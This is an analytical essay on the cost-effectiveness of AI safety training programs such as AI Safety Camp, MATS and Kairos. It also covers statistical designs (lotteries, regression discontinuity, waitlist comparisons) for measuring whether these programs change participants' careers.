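Arb Research also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, which were all online and long enough ago for later work to have appeared. Of these, 21 first published on AI or AI safety after the camp, not counting their camp project or its follow-ups. Holton and Yagudin then excluded people who already had research experience in AI or a related field. This left eight people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed careers toward AI safety. They considered this the most reasonable of their estimates and put a 70% probability on a rate between 5% and 10%.

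The organizers had proposed spending $60,000 to $300,000 a year, and the study assumed about 100 participants. The table applies four conversion rates to the lowest and highest budgets.

| Conversion rate | Basis | Cost each at $60,000 a year | Cost each at $300,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20.8% | All 21 with first publications | $2,900 | $14,400 |
| 10% | Top of the study's range | $6,000 | $30,000 |
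| 5% | Bottom of the study's range | $12,000 | $60,000 |
| 1.6% | Survey minimum | $37,000 | $187,000 |

The study gives only the middle two rows, which range from $6,000 to $60,000, with $12,000 and $30,000 as its middle estimates. The full table ranges from $2,900 to $187,000. The budget accounts for a factor of five in that range, and the conversion rate for a factor of 13.

Eight is also a small number, so even if the study classified everyone correctly, the 95% interval for the rate runs from about 4% to 15%. The more serious problem is that the eight might have changed direction even without the camp. The study acknowledges that the camp attracts people who are already interested in AI safety and may not have needed it. On the other hand, counting publications misses anyone who went into policy, operations or unpublished work at a company.

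Holton had expected the camp to have changed hardly anyone's career, and was surprised by how many people's it seemed to have changed. He and Yagudin name Fabien Roger, who went on to Redwood Research, as representative of the eight. Naming people lets others check the cases.

### Comparing the camp with grants

Arb Research had no comparable figures for programs like MATS, so it used grants from the Long-Term Future Fund for comparison. Grants that paid people to build their skills in AI safety averaged $53,000 a year. Arb argues that the camp would compare favorably even if every such grant created a new researcher.

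But $53,000 is an annual rate, not the size of a typical grant. A grant for six months of training costs about $27,000, which is within the camp's middle range. According to the study, grant recipients may also be further along in their careers. If a person needs the camp first and a grant afterward, the cost of producing that researcher is the sum of the two.

The study also compares creating a researcher, for which it now uses a figure of about $40,000, with paying an existing one for a year, which costs about $80,000. Its tentative conclusion is that creating one is better, but that depends on who pays the new researcher afterward. If a university or company does, the safety donor gets the later work for free. If the same donor pays for five years, the total is $440,000, or $88,000 per year of research, compared with $80,000 for an existing researcher. The extra 10% is worth paying only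 if there are too few good researchers to fund or the new one will be better. The study does not establish whether the field was short of researchers or money.

### The camp's funding debate

AI Safety Camp used the study's preliminary result in an appeal to donors. Its organizers were running the ninth camp without funding and said they could not do so again. They told readers that the camp created one new researcher per $12,000 to $30,000, leaving out the wider range.

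One critic objected that the assessment wasn't independent because the camp had commissioned it. An organizer replied that Gavin Leech, a co-founder of Arb, had deliberately stepped back and put Holton in charge because Holton had no connection to the camp. But Yagudin had attended early camps, and the organizer agreed that readers should treat the report with some skepticism. Leech is also the study's example of a typical researcher who called the camp pivotal. These ties are a reason to check the report's judgment calls, especially which eight of the 21 to count. However, Arb published the 1.6% figure, which it might have left out if it were trying to please the client.

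The critic also argued that a few researchers produce most of the value, so an evaluator should add up the value of alumni's research instead of counting researchers. An organizer agreed that this mattered and said the camp had some very successful alumni, but was less certain how successful they would have been without the camp.

A larger, less selective camp could also easily have a different conversion rate from the three earlier camps that Arb studied. The fourth camp had 32 participants, while the ninth had 130 people on 26 projects, many led by people who weren't established mentors. The organizers considered the lower selectivity an advantage, because the camp could take promising people whom more selective programs had missed, and some of them later got into MATS.

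A former participant guessed that the camp was about 50 times cheaper than MATS. The organizers' figures were $600 to $3,000 per participant, compared with a guess of $50,000 for MATS, so MATS could be 17 to 83 times as expensive. At Kidd's later figure of $40,800 per additional fellow, MATS would cost more than the camp's $30,000 per new researcher even if every fellow entered the field because of MATS. If 15% did, each new researcher would cost $272,000.

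That comparison is unfair to MATS, whose main goal is to get people into safety careers faster. The formula doesn't count the benefit when a fellow who would have entered the field anyway starts a year sooner or does better research.

### Quality-adjusted research years

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) used a model that counts better research for more. The model, described in *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research*, measures the value of programs in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs). One QARY is 2,000 hours of work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability for the machine-learning field and at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, which means making AI systems resist inputs designed to fool them.

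The expected number of QARYs from one participant is

$$Q=s\,a\int_0^{60}h(t)\,v(t)\,p(t)\,d(t)\,k(t)\,dt$$

where $t$ is the number of years from now. The constants $s$ and $a$ are the values of the person's role and ability compared with those of an average research scientist. Inside the integral, $h$ is the amount of research they do, $v$ the relevance of their topic, $p$ their productivity compared with their peak, $d$ the discount on later work, and $k$ the chance that they are still in AI. The program's benefit is the difference between $Q$ with the program and $Q$ without it, added up over all participants.

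The simplest example is a program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work from two years from now until 60 years from now. With the program, they would all choose a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness. Without it, they would choose one with no relevance to safety. All the other weights are 1, and there is no discount, so the benefit is

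$$10\times 0.02\times(60-2)=11.6\text{ QARYs}$$

That is 58 QARYs per $1 million, assuming that none of the ten would have done any relevant research without the program. If nine of them would have chosen the same relevant topic anyway, the result falls to 5.8.

The full model adds more realistic assumptions in stages. The table shows QARYs per $1 million after each stage for four programs. The Atlas Fellowship was a ten-day program for high school students, and ML Safety Scholars was the CAIS summer course mentioned earlier. The student group is hypothetical but resembles those at Harvard and MIT. The stipends pay undergraduates to do safety research.

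| Program | Budget | Cost and participants only | Adding career prospects | Adding ability and topic | Adding productivity, departures and discounting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship | $9 million | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student group | $350,000 | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Undergraduate stipends | $50,000 | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

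In the model, the stipends are 72 times as cost-effective as Atlas. Atlas did badly mainly because it cost so much per student, and ML Safety Scholars did badly mainly because the modelers thought it changed students' later research topics only slightly. For comparison, paying a talented scientist for a year yields 170 QARYs per $1 million in the model, and paying a PhD student for five years yields 35.

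These results depend on weights that people could reasonably dispute. A professor counts as ten research scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student counts as a tenth of a research scientist. Research on trojans, which are hidden behaviors planted in a model, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness. The modelers say that a program's estimated impact could differ by a factor of 1,000 between two plausible views about which topics matter. That is far more than the gap between Atlas and the stipends, so their ranking could change if the programs send people into different topics.

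The modelers call their assumptions "first-pass guesses, not truths set in stone". They guessed most of the inputs secondhand, then adjusted them for consistency and for disagreements between CAIS staff and outside practitioners. Atlas's key organizers were too busy to discuss the inputs for their program, so the modelers leaned toward optimism where they were very unsure. The results were fairly stable when they tested other changes to the inputs, but some of those changes were small, such as raising or lowering graduates' chances of a research job by only about a third.

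One reader asked which inputs came from feedback surveys and other evidence, which came from the views of CAIS staff, and how the modelers had estimated differences in ability. Another was puzzled that a year of a scientist's time could be worth 84 QARYs. The answer was that the model assumes a scientist ten times as able as average working on a topic ten times as relevant, which gives 100, and small adjustments for timing and productivity reduce this to 84. A third reader found only ability values of one in the published code and asked where the ten came from.

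The figure of 140 is not a measurement, but the model is still useful for finding the source of a disagreement. Two funders who disagree about a student group can compare their guesses about the students' career prospects, the topics they will work on and what they would do without the group.

### Discounting later research

In the CAIS model, research loses 20% of its value for each year it is delayed, so a year of research eight years from now is worth $0.8^8\approx 0.17$ of a year today. This discount greatly reduces the estimated value of programs for students. In the simple example, the discount alone cuts the result from 58 to about 2.9 QARYs per $1 million.

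The argument for discounting later research is that early work has more influence on a small, growing field. The modelers suggest that if mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work internally, had started a year earlier, it might now have 20% more researchers. They also consider a 30% annual discount plausible, which would make one year of research now worth about 17 years of research done eight years from now. Others think the most useful safety research will need more advanced models than exist today. For someone who values research 20% more for each year of delay, one year of research now is worth less than a quarter of a year done eight years from now. A 20% annual discount and a 20% annual premium give values for that later research that differ by a factor of about 26.

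Discounting changes the ranking less when the programs' alumni start work at about the same time. The student group is the exception, because some of its members are already PhD students who will do research soon. It ranks first at very high discount rates and ties for last at very low ones.

The same discount allows a rough comparison between Arb Research's figures and the CAIS ones. If each new researcher from AI Safety Camp starts work in three years and spends ten years as an average scientist on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, those ten years are worth about 2.3 QARYs. At $30,000 per researcher, $1 million buys about 76 QARYs, which is between the results for ML Safety Scholars and the student group. At $187,000 per researcher, it buys about 12.

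### The talent multiplier

Money isn't the only cost of a program. Mentors could be doing research themselves, and staff could be working on something else. A talent multiplier is the amount of later safety work a program adds, divided by the work or money spent on running it. If both are in years of work, then

$$M=\frac{N\times q\times Y}{L}$$

where $Y$ is the number of years each additional researcher works in the field and $L$ is the number of years of work spent on the program. A multiplier above 1 means that the program adds more work than it uses.

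A hypothetical fellowship with 100 fellows uses 15 researcher-years of mentors' and staff members' time. If 15% of the fellows enter the field because of the program and each works there for five years, it adds 75 researcher-years. The multiplier, which is the years added divided by the years used, is then 5. If only 3% enter because of the program, it adds 15 researcher-years and the multiplier is 1, so the mentors and staff could have added as much by doing research themselves.

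The multiplier can also include acceleration. If the program with the 3% rate also gets 30 other fellows into the field six months sooner, it adds another 15 years and the multiplier doubles to 2. A program that mostly speeds people up could therefore be worthwhile even if it brings in very few new people.

But a year of a mentor's time may be worth more than a year of a beginner's. If mentors supply five of the 15 years, and each of those is worth three years of a new researcher's work, the total rises to 25 years. The multiplier then falls from 5 to 3 at the 15% rate, and from 1 to 0.6 at the 3% rate. Fellows who would otherwise have spent the summer on safety research also give up that work to attend, although the research they do during the fellowship makes up for at least part of it.

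### Budgets since 2024

Programs have published newer budgets and outcome counts, but not a better conversion rate. On the donation site Manifund, AI Safety Camp says its alumni have taken 43 jobs in AI safety and founded ten organizations. If the camp had cost $60,000 to $300,000 in each of its first seven years, each known job would have cost about $10,000 to $49,000, before subtracting jobs that alumni would have got anyway.

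The camp's 2025 appeal also shows how much the cost of an extra researcher can depend on what the money pays for. It offered donors several options, including 25 projects for $40,000, 35 projects for $70,000, and 40 projects with stipends for $300,000. With five people per project, as in the ninth camp, going from $40,000 to $70,000 would add about 50 participants. At Arb's 7.9% rate, that means four more researchers at about $7,600 each.

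The next $230,000 would add only about 25 participants, or two more researchers at around $116,000 each, because most of it would go to stipends of $1,000 to $1,500 per person. To bring the cost down to $30,000 per researcher, the stipends would have to produce about six more researchers from the rest of the group. They might do so by helping people finish projects instead of taking side jobs, but the camp's average cost can't show whether they do.

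AI Safety Camp also reports that its projects went on to receive $1.4 million in grants, which suggests that outside funders thought some of the projects were worth continuing. But much of the money came from AI safety funders, so it is also part of what the field paid for the results.

At MATS, the stipend and computing budget for the ten-week autumn 2026 program come to about $30,000 per fellow, not counting housing, meals and travel, so Kidd's figure of $40,800 looks reasonable.

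Kairos has grown much faster than either program. Open Philanthropy's *Kairos Project AI Safety University Group Support* records an early grant of $886,285, and Kairos says it trained over 600 people in its first year. It gave student groups $1.4 million in that time, or $17,500 for each of the roughly 80 people it later found working in full-time safety jobs. That figure excludes staff and Kairos's other costs.

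Kairos would have to bring more than 830 people into the field with its new $50 million to match even Arb's pessimistic estimate of $60,000 per researcher. That is about three-quarters of the number who worked full-time on AI safety in 2025. Kairos has concentrated on programs that can add participants at little cost, but this keeps the cost per researcher low only if the additional participants are about as likely to enter the field as the earlier ones. Kairos may also produce founders or exceptional researchers worth far more than $60,000 each, in which case it would need fewer people.

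### If there is less time left

All these estimates assume that alumni will have years to do useful work. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. It defines this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. It also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

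In the discussion of *Do AI safety talent programmes work*, Kidd said that MATS's most valuable results, such as new research organizations, typically take 6 to 18 months after the program to appear. For a cohort that finishes in early 2027, they would appear between mid-2027 and late 2028. An undergraduate who joins a student group now may not start a research job until after that.

Raising the discount rate is one way to allow for this. Suppose one program's alumni start work immediately and another's start in four years. At a 20% discount, the second program needs 2.4 times as many new researchers to produce the same value, and at 50% it needs 16 times as many.

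A funder can also calculate an expected value. Suppose there is a 50% chance that human safety research stops being useful after one year and a 50% chance that nothing changes. Each new researcher in the hypothetical fellowship would contribute three useful years on average instead of five, so the multipliers would fall from 5 and 1 to 3 and 0.6. A student who starts in two years would contribute 2.5 years on average, not much less than someone who starts now. Slow programs therefore keep much of their value for a funder who is unsure about the forecast, unless research done before AI takes over is worth far more than research done in a slower world.

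Accelerating someone's entry into the field matters more when time is short. If they have five useful years ahead of them, entering a year sooner is worth a fifth as much as entering at all. If they have only two, the fraction rises to half. Short timelines therefore favor programs like MATS over introductory courses, even if few alumni of such programs entered the field because of them.

Other alumni's work could still be useful after human research stops being useful, because people may still need to check what AI systems produce, write regulations and decide whether companies should release new models. Lifland and colleagues also call for a pause or substantial slowdown in frontier AI development. If governments or companies agreed to one, people now taking their first course would have more time to contribute, and some might be needed to enforce it.

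## Comparing accepted and rejected applicants

Cost models require an estimate of how many alumni would have entered the field without the program. Rejected applicants could help provide one, since they wanted the same training at the same time but didn't receive it. But none of the 17 programs that Thomas-Walters audited had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group. No AI safety program appears to have done so since, though ML4Good plans to.

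Programs already have most of the data they would need for this comparison. According to Thomas-Walters, they reject a large majority of applicants, score them numerically and keep their contact details. MATS has published 31 analyses of its selection process. These cover how mentors rated the people it admitted and what those people published, but not what happened to the applicants it rejected.

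### Studies of similar programs

In the nearest published study, Fodor and Tidmarsh (2024) surveyed people who attended EAGxAustralia 2023, a local effective altruism conference, just before the event and six months later. They asked 20 questions with numerical answers, on subjects such as donations, friends in the community and job applications. They asked the same questions of a control group of non-attendees, recruited mainly through a mailing list and Facebook groups.

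They then compared the change in one group with the change in the other, a method called difference-in-differences. It removes any gap between the groups that stays constant, but it assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference. That assumption is doubtful here because the groups were so different. Attendees started with an average of 12.9 friends in the community, compared with 4.9 for non-attendees, and had applied for far more jobs and grants.

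Donations were the only outcome whose change differed significantly between attendees and non-attendees. Attendees gave A$43 more than before, and non-attendees gave A$1,263 less. Fodor and Tidmarsh suspect this difference is an artifact, because many Australians donate just before the tax year ends in June, a period only the first survey covered. Leaving out a few people who probably donate once a year cut the gap from A$1,306 to A$341.

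This is only weak evidence that the conference had no effect, since 38 attendees and 40 non-attendees answered both surveys. Willem Sleegers's calculator for the study's statistical power suggests that the study had about a 23% chance of detecting differences of the size it observed. An 80% chance would have required around 200 people per group. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports these conferences, said that it mainly hopes a few attendees will find new jobs or collaborators, and a small survey would probably miss those few.

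Animal Advocacy Careers (AAC) ran an experiment much closer to a test of a fellowship. AAC randomly chose about half of the applicants to two of its services, inviting 161 of 321 to a nine-week online course and 68 of 134 to a one-hour advising call. It sent the others an apology saying it couldn't provide the service. Six months later, people offered a call reported more career-related actions than the control group. For example, the share who said they had a new role that could help animals was about 10 percentage points higher. People offered the course reported more changes to their career plans than the control group. When Rethink Priorities reanalyzed the data with different methods, the effects were similar in size but none was statistically significant.

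The main weakness of these trials was that people in the control group were less likely to answer the second survey. Suppose each group has 160 people, the course has no effect on whether they change jobs, and 48 people in each group (30%) do. If everyone offered the course is equally likely to reply, about 30% of their replies will report a job change. But if 50% of the job changers in the control group reply, compared with 70% of the rest, only 23% of the control group's replies will report one, and the course will appear to have raised the rate by seven percentage points.

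AAC also looked up applicants' jobs on LinkedIn, which doesn't depend on who replies, and found those results promising too. It checked 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which is early for a career change. An AI safety program could run the same check later.

Even with random admission, comparing very small groups can reliably detect only large effects. Around 2012, the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, randomly admitted 15 applicants to its early workshops and kept 17 as controls. A year later, it found no clear rise in income, happiness or exercise. With groups that small, a fellowship would have to raise the share of people working in AI safety by nearly 50 percentage points for the comparison to have a good chance of detecting the effect.

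### Which applicants to compare

In a hypothetical fellowship, 70% of fellows have safety jobs 18 months after the admission decision, and 55% would have had them anyway, so the true effect is 15 percentage points. The table uses made-up rates to show what an evaluator would find with different comparison groups.

| Comparison group | Share with safety jobs | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|
| All rejected applicants | 20% | 50 points |
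| Rejected applicants with similar CVs | 40% | 30 points |
| Near-miss applicants | 50% | 20 points |
| Losers of a lottery among equally strong applicants | 55% | 15 points |

Comparing fellows with everyone the program rejected accurately measures the program's effect only if selection was effectively random. In MATS's summer 2026 round, the rejected group included 212 people who didn't pass the initial screen, so their careers provide little evidence of what fellows would have done without the program.

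An evaluator can instead match each fellow with a rejected applicant who has similar education, experience and publications. This works if the two don't differ in any other way that affects their careers. But the program had some reason to prefer the fellow, and if the reason was a better interview, the CV won't show it. The advantage of matching is that it can estimate the effect on typical fellows, including fairly strong ones, if they have good matches.

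A near-miss applicant is a rejected applicant whose score was just below the admission cutoff. Programs that keep a waitlist already have a list of such people. Comparing them with the last people admitted assumes that the two groups would have had similar careers without the program. This assumption is more plausible when scores predict later work poorly, as they seem to at MATS. However, the comparison estimates the program's effect only on people who barely got in.

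The remaining bias can also make a program look less effective than it is. Lateral Workshop, a three-day program for experienced professionals, received over 700 applications for its first cohort. Jacob writes in *Lateral Workshop applications* that it had to turn down some top candidates and gave priority to people it thought it could help more. If it judged this correctly, some of the applicants it narrowly rejected were more likely than the participants to enter the field on their own, and comparing the two groups would understate the workshop's effect.

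A regression discontinuity design estimates a program's effect by comparing people just above and just below an admission cutoff. It also allows for the fact that people with higher scores tend to do better anyway. The evaluator plots outcomes against scores, fits one line to the people above the cutoff and another to those below, and measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. If $X$ is the score, $c$ the cutoff and $Y$ the outcome, the effect is

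$$\lim_{x\downarrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]-\lim_{x\uparrow c}E[Y\mid X=x]$$

In the example, the two lines might reach the cutoff at 67% and 52%, which gives the correct effect of 15 percentage points. The design assumes that nothing but admission changes abruptly at the cutoff, and that staff don't adjust scores to get favorites over it. If 40 people scored just above the cutoff and only 15 just below, somebody probably adjusted the scores. Like the near-miss comparison, this design doesn't directly measure the program's effect on the strongest fellows.

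A lottery among similar applicants requires the fewest assumptions, because chance makes the accepted and rejected groups alike on average, even in qualities nobody recorded. The University of Chicago Education Lab's *Randomized Controlled Trials* describes a control group as having access to every service except the one being tested. For a fellowship, those services would include other fellowships. The result applies to the applicants in the draw, so a lottery among all strong applicants covers more of the people a program admits than a lottery among borderline applicants does.

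### How many people a study needs

Let $p_1$ be the share of people in the field with the program and $p_0$ the share without it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, a lottery needs about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_0(1-p_0)\,]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

people in each group. For 50% against 35%, that is $7.84\times0.4775/0.0225$, or about 170.

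A discontinuity design fits a line to each group's outcomes and compares the two lines at the admission cutoff, where each line ends. If scores are spread evenly over the range studied, the estimate at the end of a line has four times the variance of the group's average, so the design needs four times as many people as a comparison of averages for the same precision.

| In the field with and without the program | Needed per group in a lottery | Needed on each side of a cutoff |
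|---|---|---|
| 50% and 20% | 36 | 140 |
| 50% and 35% | 170 | 670 |
| 50% and 40% | 380 | 1,500 |
| 50% and 45% | 1,600 | 6,200 |

Fodor and Tidmarsh recommended that a larger conference randomize about 60 borderline applicants. This would avoid most of the bias in their study, but a trial with 30 people in each group could reliably detect only effects of about 35 points or more.

LASR Labs has 12 to 16 people in a cohort, so it would take about 12 rounds to admit 170 people by lottery. ARENA, with about 30, would take about six. A discontinuity study would take even longer. If half of the people MATS offers places each round are close enough to a cutoff to be useful, MATS would need about 11 rounds to reach 670 of them, or nearly four years at its current pace.

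Thomas-Walters therefore suggests pooling applicants from several programs. Evaluators could measure how far each applicant scored from their program's cutoff, then combine the data. The resulting average effect could hide that one program was excellent and another useless. But a shared dataset would also show when an applicant rejected by one program got into another, which a single program may never find out.

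A reader of her proposal warned that a study too small to detect a realistic effect could lead people to conclude that the programs don't work. Publishing the full range of plausible effects would help prevent this. An estimated gain of 5 points with a margin of error of 15 is compatible with anything from a loss of 10 points to a gain of 20, so a funder shouldn't treat it as zero.

### What MATS could learn from summer 2026

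Regression discontinuity is harder to apply to MATS than it would be if numerical scores alone decided admission. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 1,991 of the 2,203 applicants passed the initial screen and 804 reached the last stage. About 600 people reached that stage on their scores, and others reached it in different ways. Mentors then gave 519 people a work test, an interview or a ranking. They ranked 189, of whom 126 received offers and 63 went on a waitlist.

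The score cutoff before the last stage looks like a natural place for a discontinuity design, but getting past it didn't guarantee anyone a fellowship. An evaluator would have to calculate

effect of a place = jump in outcomes at the cutoff ÷ jump in the chance of a place

If crossing the cutoff raised an applicant's chance of a place by 10 percentage points, and a place raised their chance of entering the field by 15 points, the share of applicants entering the field would rise by only 1.5 points at the cutoff. A study would need more than 60,000 people on each side of the cutoff to detect that difference.

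MATS may not have applied a clean cutoff. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looks at the 14 lowest-scoring people who advanced by the regular route on the empirical track, which covers experimental research. Mentors ranked none of them. Their average score was 0.06, compared with 1.78 for the 892 people rejected at that stage. With a clean cutoff, everyone who advanced would have scored higher than everyone rejected, so either some scores are wrong or missing, or something other than the score decided these cases.

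There is no clear cutoff within the last stage either. In the table in MATS's *How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?*, mentors ranked 19%, 7% and 30% of the applicants in the lowest three tenths, 2% in the next tenth and 28% in the one after that. Overall, they ranked 32 of the 173 people in the lowest three tenths (18%), compared with 130 of all 575 (23%). These figures contradict the paper's conclusion that applicants in the lowest tenths "essentially never get ranked".

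That leaves the waitlist as the most promising comparison group. But if 50% of the 126 people with offers and 35% of the 63 on the waitlist ended up in the field, the 15-point difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points. A study of this size would detect a true difference of 15 points only about half the time. Adding the 330 people whom mentors tested or interviewed but didn't rank would raise that chance to over 80%, but it would also increase selection bias.

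Each mentor ranked applicants separately, so the waitlisted applicants weren't necessarily weaker than those with offers. Someone ranked third by a very popular mentor might be a better researcher than someone ranked first by a less popular one. It would be fairer to compare applicants just above and just below the cutoff on each mentor's list, then combine the results. With about 100 mentors and only 63 people on the waitlist, many lists would have no waitlisted applicants to compare. An evaluator would also have to check whether applicants below one mentor's cutoff had offers from another.

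According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 108 people accepted offers, 40 of them to work with their first-choice mentor or research group. Comparisons with rejected applicants should count the 18 who declined as part of the offered group. They may have declined because they had better jobs, so removing them would make the two groups less alike. For the same reason, they would be a poor comparison group on their own.

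### Thomas-Walters's proposed study

Thomas-Walters proposes that programs start with past applicants. Programs would take the scores they already have for these applicants and use public records to find out who was working full-time on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision. Publications would be a secondary outcome. They wouldn't have to survey anyone or change how they admit people.

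Her proposal requires care with personal data, because applicants gave programs their information for an admission decision, not for research into their careers. She says a program should therefore either ask past applicants for new consent or document a legitimate interest in using their data without it. Researchers would work with coded records instead of names and wouldn't report on individuals. For future rounds, programs could ask for permission with a checkbox on the application form.

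Readers suggested further ways to keep a program from tilting the result in its own favor. The program could publish its definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data, which would also make it harder to run the study privately and release it only if the result is good. It could also have someone classify the jobs without knowing who was admitted. Because a LinkedIn profile may mention the fellowship, one person could copy out each applicant's current job and another could classify it.

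Measuring outcomes 18 months after the admissions decision may be too soon for MATS. A fellow who starts two months after getting an offer, does the 12-week program and then takes a 12-month extension finishes about 17 months after the decision. Narrowly rejected applicants have had all that time to look for work. Researchers would have to decide in advance whether the extension counts as a safety job, and the result could depend heavily on that choice.

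For a program that aims to get people into the field sooner, a better measure is how long each person has worked in it. For example, if fellows had worked in AI safety for an average of 14 of the 24 months after the admissions decision and near misses for 10, the gain so far would be four months per person, even if equal numbers from each group were in the field at the end of that period. Thomas-Walters has pointed out that time to a first role would also suit this kind of study.

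### Arguments about time and mentors

Some of the objections apply to a lottery but not to a study of past applicants. When a reader suggested randomizing admission among the best applicants for one MATS round, Kidd replied that every cohort matters because artificial general intelligence may be only a few years away. Kidd added that admitting slightly worse fellows could waste the best mentors' time, and that the most important results take 6 to 18 months to appear.

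Thomas-Walters answered that being short of time is a reason to study past applicants, because doing so wouldn't make any cohort worse. MATS also wouldn't have to wait for results, since it made its summer 2025 decisions more than 18 months ago and could look those applicants up now. However, MATS didn't fully centralize its application review until 2026. Before that, mentors' groups reviewed their own applicants, so an evaluator would have to compare people within each group.

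Kidd also objects that mentors, not staff, choose the fellows. Mentors are unpaid volunteers, and he said that MATS has no way to make them take fellows they don't want and would upset them if it did. MATS could work around this by asking mentors to name two applicants they would be equally happy to take for the same place, then choosing between them by coin toss. Mentors with a clear favorite wouldn't take part. If 40 mentors named a pair each round, MATS would have 170 pairs after four or five rounds, or about a year and a half. The full results would take another 18 months, so the lottery makes sense only for someone who thinks the answer will still matter in three years.

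If mentors can't tell two applicants apart, picking one on a hunch isn't obviously fairer than tossing a coin. Rejecting someone by coin toss may still seem unfair, particularly if they could have been the top choice. MATS could explain the rules before people apply, and one reader suggested that applicants who lose the draw get a certificate saying they qualified for it.

Kidd also asked what MATS would gain from a trial. He thought it might help funders compare fellowships with other ways of reducing AI risk, and help staff choose more useful work. The reader who had proposed the trial thought its main benefit would be learning how the program helps, for example whether fellows get more jobs but not better ones. A study of past applicants could answer some of the same questions, less reliably but at much lower cost, so it seems sensible to start there.

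### The best fellows and the borderline ones

A near-miss study can't directly measure a program's effect on fellows who were certain to get in, and people who run these programs often think those fellows do most of the good. The ML4Good rater who expects the top three participants to matter most said that nobody comparable gets rejected. When another reader raised a similar concern, Thomas-Walters replied that the most impressive applicants are the most likely to enter the field without help, so the program may make more difference to borderline participants.

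A program can help the best fellows start sooner or do better work, even if she is right about whether they enter the field. As she acknowledges, her design is more useful for deciding whether to fund 70 places instead of 60 than for deciding whether the program should exist. To measure a program's effect on the strongest fellows, evaluators would have to rely on matched comparisons or detailed case studies, unless the program were willing to reject some of them at random.

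ML4Good also doesn't always admit a fixed number of people. If it has room for 25 and only 15 meet its standard, it admits 15. This rules out a lottery among qualified applicants, because all of them get in. A discontinuity design is still possible as long as staff set the standard before they score applications. An absolute standard may be easier to study than MATS's process, where an applicant's chances depend on which mentors they choose.

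### What happens to people after rejection

Many rejected applicants try again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 567 of about 2,200 applicants for summer 2026 had applied before. Mentors ranked 15% of these returning applicants, compared with 6% of first-time applicants. With three rounds a year, an applicant who was narrowly rejected could apply at least four more times within 18 months.

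The usual solution is to keep everyone in the group they were in after their first application, then adjust for how many people in each group eventually attended. Suppose 90% of the people offered a place attend, and 30% of near misses attend later. If the two groups' outcomes differ by 9 points, attending has an effect of 9 ÷ (0.9 − 0.3) = 15 points. This assumes that attending later helps as much as attending earlier, so the estimate could be misleading if the near misses who got in later had only just finished the program when outcomes were measured.

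Other narrowly rejected applicants will join a different fellowship. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that over 10% of people who completed one fellowship went on to do another, and the share could easily be higher among people who were turned down. The comparison then measures only what the program adds beyond other fellowships, but that is still what a funder needs to know when deciding whether to renew the program's grant.

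Rejection can also affect applicants. If it discourages some near misses and lowers their rate of entry from 55% to 50%, a program with an effect of 15 points will appear to have one of 20. The extra 5 points come from the harm done by rejection rather than from the training.

A helpful rejection can have the opposite effect. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, some of which direct people to other programs. MATS sent detailed feedback on their work test to at least one applicant who reached its last stage. The Horizon Career Accelerator invites its top rejected applicants to an expenses-paid workshop in Washington and adds them to lists of promising candidates. If this help gets narrowly rejected applicants into the field, comparing them with participants will understate the main program's effect.

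Programs could study this cheaply by sending a random half of the applicants they narrowly reject the usual letter, and the other half a letter saying how close they came and where to apply next. Nobody would lose a place, and mentors wouldn't have to do anything. If many more people in the second group were working in AI safety 18 months later, a better letter would be one of the least expensive ways to bring people into the field.

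## Evidence from job training, universities and science grants

Economists have used lotteries and admission cutoffs for decades to evaluate other programs that choose among applicants. The effect sizes they found can't be assumed to apply to AI safety programs. But their work shows how inaccurate simpler methods can be, and when people who have already passed a selection process still gain from training.

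### Checking other methods against an experiment

LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, tried to estimate a job program's effect without using the experiment that had already measured it. The program, the National Supported Work Demonstration, gave temporary jobs and counseling in the mid-1970s to Americans with very poor prospects, including women on welfare, former offenders and high school dropouts. Its administrators randomly assigned qualified applicants to the program or to a control group. In LaLonde's sample of 1,185 women and 722 men, the program raised later annual earnings by $851 for women and $886 for men.

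He then ignored the control group and compared the trainees with people from national surveys, as evaluators without an experiment usually did. The table shows his results using one such group, a large sample of household heads.

| Method | Estimated effect for women | Estimated effect for men |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment | $851 | $886 |
| Difference in earnings after the program | −$3,357 | −$15,578 |
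| Same, adjusted for age, schooling and race | −$2,143 | −$8,067 |
| Difference in earnings growth | $3,097 | $425 |
| Adjusted for earlier earnings and everything else recorded | $2,097 | −$1,228 |

The household heads had earned far more than the trainees to begin with, so it isn't surprising that the simplest comparison failed. But the more careful methods also gave estimates that differed by thousands of dollars, and for men, some estimates showed that the program helped while others showed that it harmed.

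A much smaller comparison group gave estimates of around $3,000, more than $2,000 too high, even though it looked more trustworthy. It consisted of 118 women who had received welfare and were out of work, and whose earlier earnings were within about $100 of the trainees'. Different statistical methods also gave similar estimates for this group, which evaluators usually take as a good sign.

Methods have improved since then. Imbens and Xu (2025), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, conclude that estimates from newer methods sometimes match experimental results, especially when evaluators first drop people who have no close counterpart in the other group. Imbens and Xu also recommend placebo tests, which estimate a program's "effect" on something it could not have changed, such as earnings before it began. If that estimate isn't close to zero, the groups probably differ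 in ways the evaluator hasn't accounted for. LaLonde's data mostly fail this test even with modern methods.

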